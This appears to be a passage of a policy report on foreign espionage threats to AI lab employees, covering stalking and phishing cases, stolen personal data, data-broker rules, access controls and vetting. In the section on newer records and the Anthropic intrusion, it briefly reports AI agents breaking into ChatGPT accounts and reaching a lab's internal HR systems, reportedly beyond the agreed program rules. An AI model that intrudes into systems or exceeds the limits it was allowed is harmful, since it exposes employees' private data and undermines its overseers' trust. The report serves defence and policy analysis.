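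In November 2026 US prosecutors charged Igor Andreevich D'iu, a Russian national, with acting as an agent of Russia, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. They did not name the company whose employees he is accused of spying on, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is understood to be Palantir. An FBI official said the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded D'iu. No prosecutor has made a comparable claim about Saudi Arabia in the OpenAI case.

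D'iu's handlers allegedly recruited him through Telegram. He entered the United States illegally from Mexico and began watching employees around the company's office in Palo Alto, California. He photographed their laptop screens at two nearby cafés. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely to collect data from any employees within range. Court filings do not establish whether this produced anything.

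The handlers sent D'iu "target packages" on employees, including an executive. The packages listed each person's home address, relatives and career history, and assessed their strengths and weaknesses. D'iu was supposed to check the addresses by dressing as a food delivery driver and knocking on doors. Investigators found that all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to company employees.

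Police became involved after D'iu followed a woman who worked there for nearly 30 miles toward San Francisco. She tried to lose him, and he allegedly ran a red light to keep up. She called 911 and drove to a patrol car. D'iu told police he had wanted to ask her on a date. He then changed cars and left California on his handlers' orders, but came back several weeks later.

He allegedly received $45,000 for this in three cash payments. Before each handover he sent his handlers a photograph of a dollar bill, so that the courier could identify him by checking its serial number. He later told investigators that his handlers had told him he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine.

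The pursuit was frightening, but it is less clear that it was meant to frighten her. The handlers seem to have been gathering information about where people lived and what their lives were like, and D'iu may just have been bad at following someone unnoticed. Martin's account of the charges includes no threat or demand made to any employee. On that account, this is a case of surveillance and alleged stalking, and nobody has shown that it was an attempt to coerce anyone into cooperating. But a service that knows where an engineer's relatives live has much of what it would need to attempt coercion.

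The target packages are also the closest public match to the "intelligence targeting packages" Barr warned about in 2020, though the accused state here is Russia and prosecutors have not explained where the information came from. It could have come from stolen files. Palantir does government work, so OPM may have held files on some of its older employees, and some officials suspected that China had shared OPM data with Russia.

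The addresses suggest a newer source. If one person in ten moves each year, about 39 percent of people would still live in 2026 at the address Equifax had for them in 2017. The chance that four addresses taken straight from that data would all still be right is about 2 percent. The handlers could have started with stolen files and updated them, but they could also have bought the addresses and relatives' names from a data broker and found the career histories on LinkedIn. D'iu had searched Google for employees' home addresses.

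AI labs have offices in the same part of California, and the methods D'iu allegedly used would work just as well on their staff. Russia reportedly chose Palantir because of its software's role in a war, and a lab whose models an army uses could attract attention for the same reason.

### Emails from an AI expert

On October 1, 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers aligned with China had been posing as well-known people in AI. They wrote to experts to propose a joint project, then steered them to websites that steal passwords. They impersonated an Anthropic employee, among others, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

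The hackers targeted policy experts rather than AI labs, though headlines about the Anthropic employee could suggest otherwise. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* reports that Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the recent campaign and described them as people working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint took this as a sign of interest in American policymaking, and not only in stealing technology.

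The hackers also impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official. Alex Engler, who had also worked at the White House, got an email in her name inviting him to join an AI policy project. He found it slightly odd, asked others in the field and worked out that it was fake. The hackers needed to know only who Parker was, what Engler worked on and how to reach him, most of which is public for people in their positions. None of the details in the published account would have had to come from an SF-86.

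Proofpoint based its attribution on the hackers' malware, their internet infrastructure and their choice of targets, which matched what Chinese intelligence wants to know. The malware and infrastructure are ordinary technical evidence, but relying on the targets makes the reasoning slightly circular, because they help to identify the hackers as Chinese and then serve as evidence of China's interests. Still, Proofpoint had watched the group since at least 2025, so it wasn't relying on one set of emails. China has long denied this kind of hacking.

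The main lesson for AI lab staff is that a stranger can use their names without ever contacting them. An invitation is more convincing to someone outside Anthropic if it uses the name of a person known to work there.

### Applicants using false names

Anthropic told investors before it went public in November 2026 that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and actors backed by foreign states could pressure employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

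The statement about false identities is stronger evidence than the warning about pressure on staff. Companies list nearly everything that might go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has tried to pressure staff. The other statement describes something that had already happened, and a company can get into serious trouble for inventing facts in a filing. It's good evidence that people using false identities applied, but it doesn't show who they were, how many there were, or whether they wanted secrets or just a salary.

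The Equifax data would help an applicant pose as a real American. But criminals sell the same details cheaply, and nobody has publicly linked Anthropic's applicants to any particular data theft.

### Was anyone recruited?

None of the cases above includes an allegation that a foreign spy service recruited someone at an AI lab, as Chinese officers recruited former American officials in the older cases. The most prominent recent suspicion about personal ties concerns someone outside the labs.

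Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). NPR said he resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News, and the board said his return posed no national security risk.

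### Sorting the cases

| Method | Case | Alleged foreign link | Personal information used | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an insider | OpenAI recorder | Saudi national; no state accused of directing him | Where and when executives met | The charge itself, and any Saudi role |
| Theft by an insider | Former Google engineer | China | None needed | Little about the theft, since a jury convicted him |
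| Impersonation | Emails to AI policy experts | China, according to Proofpoint | Experts' names and fields of work | Which Chinese organization, if any, gave the orders |
| Infiltration | False applicants to Anthropic | None named | False identities of unknown origin | Who they were and what they wanted |
| Recruitment | No public allegation involving an AI lab | – | – | – |
| Coercion | Surveillance of Palantir employees | Russia | Addresses, relatives, careers, strengths and weaknesses | The charges, and whether anyone meant to threaten the employees |

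Two of these cases have no obvious connection to the stolen files, because the accused were employees who already had inside access. In the Palantir and Anthropic cases, the source of the personal information is unknown, so it may have come from stolen data. The Proofpoint case has the most direct link to China, the country suspected of holding the files, but it required the least private information.

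These cases, like the older spy cases, are only the ones that somebody noticed and reported. For example, OpenAI happened to sweep the right room, and a woman in Palo Alto noticed the car behind her.

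## How exposed are AI lab staff, and what would protect them?

AI lab staff are more exposed through newer records than through the OPM and Equifax data, especially records held by their employers and their employers' software suppliers. Most staff are probably not in the OPM files, and many of the younger and foreign-born ones aren't in the Equifax data either.

### Who is in the old files?

OPM's background investigation files mostly cover people who applied for a federal investigation by mid-2014 and their spouses or partners. Someone who applied at 22 that year is now about 34. The files cover about one American adult in twelve, but probably a much smaller share of AI lab staff, many of whom are young, grew up abroad or have never worked for a government.

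The main exceptions are former officials, some of whom the labs hired to protect against spies. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, as Constantin reports. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies. Apart from the former CIA officers, these people may well have an old SF-86 among the stolen files, though they should be better than most at recognizing a foreign intelligence recruiter.

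A researcher who never applied for a security clearance may still be listed on the form of a parent or college roommate who did. Nobody knows how many lab staff are listed only this way.

The Equifax data cover more of the staff than the OPM data but contain less about each person. Anyone under 27 now was a minor during the 2017 theft and probably had no credit record. People who first came to the United States after that aren't in the American data. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 3,000 of whom were adults living in the United States in 2017. If the hackers took the Social Security numbers of 58 percent of them, the same share as for all adults, about 1,740 employees, or roughly a third of the staff, would be in the data. Many of their addresses would be out of date.

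Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said the OPM files would stay valuable until the people in them "age off", as Wilde recounts. The share of AI lab staff who appear in the files falls faster than it would through aging alone, because the labs keep hiring people who were never in them.

### What newer records hold

Newer records fall into four groups. Employers' personnel and pay systems hold salaries, stock awards, performance reviews and immigration paperwork. Vendors hold copies of some of these records, along with job applications and meeting transcripts. Data brokers sell addresses, relatives' names and sometimes phone locations. Professional profiles show where people work and what they work on.

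An employer's records are often the most sensitive of these because they are current and most of their details aren't for sale. Unlike an SF-86 from 2014, a performance review can reveal a grievance from last month.

Staff also create revealing records that they don't think of as personnel files, such as chatbot conversations. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Some people discuss their health, marriages and bosses with a chatbot, so their accounts could reveal more than any record their employer holds.

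### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses in the company's systems under agreed rules. Its agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which retells a *Washington Post* report.

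The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

Cathedral's draft report described this as a wake-up call for American companies, since weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organizations. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

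Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had reached only a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held some business contact details and basic user account records, but not source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the "under 12 hours" figure excludes those days.

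The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Both companies had reasons to present the facts in their own favor. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although every company finds this difficult.

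Anthropic's reassurances were mainly about its customers and models. More important for employees, both sides agree that the agents got into human resources systems, but neither has published how many employees' records the agents could reach.

Anthropic's security, like OPM's, depended on other companies. OPM's second intruder got in with a contractor's login, and Cathedral got in through vendors' software. Anthropic noticed the intrusion much sooner than OPM, which took about eleven months, but Cathedral may not have tried as hard to stay hidden as a spy service would.

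### How lab staff differ from cleared officials

The OPM files were best suited to exposing people who hide what they do, and few lab staff do that. They publish papers under their own names and list their employers on LinkedIn. A spy service doesn't need stolen records to learn that they work at a lab, and labs have no undercover officers for it to find by elimination. But outsiders usually can't see which employees can reach the model weights. A list of those people is probably the closest thing a lab has to a list of undercover officers, and it deserves similar protection.

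Lab staff are also a much smaller group than the 21.5 million people in the OPM files. A rule that wrongly flags 1 percent of people would flag about 215,000 in those files, too many to investigate. Among 5,000 known lab employees, it would flag about 50, and a few intelligence officers could assess those by hand.

A shorter list doesn't mean better odds for the spy service. If only 1 in 10,000 people is recruitable, as in the earlier example, a lab of 5,000 has on average 0.5 recruitable people, and two times out of three the list will include none. If the share is 1 in 1,000, about four of the 54 people on the list would be recruitable. Nobody knows the true share at any lab. But assessing 50 people takes so few resources that a state might try even if it expected to fail.

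Disclosure protects lab staff less than it protects officials, who have already told the government much of what a blackmailer could threaten to reveal. Lab staff usually haven't told their employer such things, so a blackmailer could threaten to do so. But a software company may not care about an old affair or a debt, and an employee who knows that can ignore the threat. The threat is more serious for someone on a work visa, who may have to leave the country if fired.

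Many lab staff are well paid, and some own stock worth far more than a spy service normally offers. The sums that Chinese intelligence paid the two Navy sailors would hardly tempt a senior AI researcher. But high earners can fall into debt, and not everyone with access to a lab's buildings is a high earner, since cleaners and contractors enter them too. High pay also does little to settle a grievance about work, and it doesn't protect a parent in another country from threats.

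### Keeping less

A lab can limit what thieves could take by deleting records it doesn't need. OPM still had files on people who had applied for federal jobs in the 1980s and never been hired. A lab could delete rejected applications and old meeting transcripts, and give fewer vendors access to staff data. A recruiter using stolen data would then have less to go on when assessing people, though a company has to keep payroll, tax and immigration records.

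Staff can also reduce the data brokers hold about them. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to every data broker registered in the state, and brokers had to start acting on those requests in August, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). This helps AI lab staff, many of whom live around San Francisco. But a request can't delete copies that brokers have already sold, and the penalties so far look small. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that one Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 over a claim that it had registered late.

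### American limits on selling data

Two sets of federal rules now limit sales of Americans' personal data to foreign rivals. The broader set, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect in April 2025. It bans Americans from selling bulk data to the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, to companies those governments control, or to people who live mainly in those countries. Vendors and employees there may still access bulk data under security conditions.

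Most of the rule applies only above a minimum number of people or devices, which the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* sets out. For a broker selling data on all 5,000 employees of an imaginary lab, it would work like this:

| Type of data | Rule applies above | Would 5,000 employees be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | Yes |
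| Biometric identifiers, such as face images | 1,000 people | Yes |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices | Yes, with one phone each |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people | No |
| Identifiers such as Social Security numbers | 100,000 people | No |

The rule adds up data over the previous 12 months, so a broker can't avoid a threshold just by splitting one large sale into several small ones. If a data set mixes several types, the lowest threshold applies to all of it. A list of 5,000 employees' debts would fall below its threshold, but adding their phones' locations would bring the whole list under the ban.

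Data marketed as being about current or recent government employees and contractors are protected with no minimum size. Lab staff don't get that protection unless they also fit that description. Extending it to them would be a simple way to close the gap, but the government would have to decide which companies count as AI labs.

The other set of rules, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, already partly fills the gap. It took effect in June 2024 and applies no matter how few people the data covers. It regulates data brokers, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as businesses that supply data about Americans without having collected it directly from them. Brokers may not provide sensitive data, including financial records, locations and government ID numbers, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any entity those countries control. In February 2026 the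 Federal Trade Commission warned 13 brokers that they had to comply, according to Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations of foreign adversary data protection* (2026). The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

Both sets of rules do more to stop open sales than secret ones. While in Chicago, Ji Chaoqun bought background reports for an MSS officer, one person at a time, with American payment cards. The Justice Department's rule forbids schemes to evade it, but a broker dealing with someone like Ji would see only a local customer. The rules also don't restrict sales to Saudi Arabia, and they don't treat employers' names or job titles as sensitive data.

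The Justice Department says the countries on its list use such data for blackmail and espionage, but its summary of the rule gives no specific case. The rules are still worth having because they make collecting data on a whole workforce more expensive and risky. They would do much less to protect one engineer already targeted by a foreign intelligence service.

### Reporting an approach

Cleared officials have rules for reporting foreign contacts and a security office to report them to. AI lab staff have only what their employer provides, and an employee who fears being fired or suspected may not report a contact.

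If each employee is even somewhat more likely to report an approach by a spy service, the lab is much more likely to learn of one. Suppose a service approaches ten people at a lab, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The lab hears of at least one approach about 40 percent of the time. If each has a 30 percent chance, that rises to 97 percent, and the lab can then warn everyone else. Staff are more likely to report an approach if the lab promises not to punish anyone who comes forward promptly, even if they have already accepted a free trip or written a paid report. That promise also weakens the hold a recruiter gets from a first small payment.

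OpenAI gives its staff counterintelligence training, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. One briefing describes how Russia tried to entrap an American diplomat by sending women with champagne to a hotel room, then tried other women and men. AI lab workers are told to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards before the cleaners arrive. The Korea Daily gets the arrested OpenAI engineer's name and age wrong, so its smaller details may be unreliable. No lab has published evidence that such training leads staff to report more approaches.

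### When a family is under threat

Threats to relatives are harder to deal with, because a company can't protect someone's mother in Nanjing. It can put the employee in touch with the FBI, pay for a lawyer, and help relatives move if they can leave. It can also temporarily remove the employee's access to the model weights without cutting their pay or damaging their career. The employee can then truthfully tell the spy service that they can't get what it wants, although the service may not believe them.

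Some recent evidence suggests that this kind of pressure matters. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) describes a US permanent resident in Oregon whom an MSS operative recruited in 2021, and who photographed a naval base in Washington state. After their arrest, both men said they had not been free to refuse the MSS. Defendants have an obvious reason to claim this, and it is unclear from the account what would have happened if they had refused. Still, someone who seems to have agreed to spy may have felt forced.

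The press accounts of labs' security measures don't mention any support for threatened families. A lab might have good reason not to publicize such a program, but its own staff would have to know about it.

### What the labs do to limit access

Recruiting or threatening an employee achieves much less if that employee can't take anything important alone. A lab can require two or more people to approve any access to the model weights and block large transfers out of the systems that hold them. These measures work without the lab having to know whether an employee is greedy, angry or frightened.

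Controls that stop any engineer from copying the weights alone can also protect staff. If a spy service knows about them, it has less reason to threaten an engineer's family. For that to work, a lab has to make the general rule public while keeping the details secret.

Anthropic requires several employees to authorize access to its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily. This is encouraging, but datasets aren't the same as model weights, and the article doesn't describe how the approvals work. Two-person approval can also fail if a busy colleague approves requests without reading them or a thief steals the second person's login.

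Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in what employees do and which documents they open. Linwei Ding later took confidential AI documents from Google, so Facade did not prevent that theft. It may have caught other people, but outsiders can't tell. Such monitoring also creates another detailed set of records on every employee, which the company has to guard.

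Some labs also restrict access to their offices or monitor staff. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that wall off parts of its offices. Meta's superintelligence lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees, and says it vets personnel strictly. Much of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. It also isn't clear which of OpenAI's measures predate the recorder incident.

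Rules about model weights don't protect what people know. No approval system will stop an engineer from describing over dinner how a lab trains its models.

### Should labs vet staff by nationality?

Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities, and better vetting is a sensible response. Checking that applicants are who they claim to be and did the work they describe can stop infiltrators before they are hired. Labs can do this for every applicant, regardless of nationality.

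It is harder to say whether labs should treat people with ties to China or another rival state as greater risks. Chinese intelligence looks for such people. Xu Yanjun first asked Ji to buy background reports on eight scientists and engineers, all born in China or Taiwan. The Korea Daily reports that in 2023 the Oregon man's wife, looking for possible sources, photographed a list of Chinese American recruits at a Navy recruiting office in California. The Chinese government can also reach relatives in China much more easily than relatives in the United States. Divided loyalties have been almost as common a motive as money among known American spies since 1990.

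But this is mostly evidence about whom Chinese intelligence approaches, and it is little help in predicting who agrees. The FBI affidavit in Ji's case describes no approach to any of the eight. All eight were American citizens, so a rule based on nationality would have missed them. One based on birthplace or ancestry would have included them, along with a great many people whom no spy service ever contacts.

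Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees were born in China, and 1 in 1,000 of them would spy for China, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. These figures, including the tenfold difference, are invented. On average, the lab would have one potential spy among the 1,000 and 0.4 among the other 4,000. If it excluded everyone born in China, it would lose about 999 loyal employees, and more than a quarter of the risk would remain. Chinese intelligence would probably adapt by approaching other people.

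Kevin Mallory and James Fondren both held top secret clearances before Chinese intelligence paid them, so they had passed much stricter checks than a private company can make. MI5, Britain's security service, said in September 2026 that a China-linked institution had funded AI and cybersecurity research in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it, and checking their nationality would not have revealed that.

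Treating staff as suspects because of their nationality also makes them less likely to report threats. A lab most needs to hear from the people China is most likely to threaten, and they won't come forward if they expect to lose their jobs. American law also generally forbids private employers to discriminate by national origin.

The case for stricter vetting is strongest for the few people who could help steal the model weights, whatever their background. A lab could ask all of them the same questions, including whether a foreign government could harm someone close to them, and use the answers mainly to decide who needs help. If the lab kept the answers, it would hold a smaller version of the files stolen from OPM, so it should record its decisions and delete the answers.
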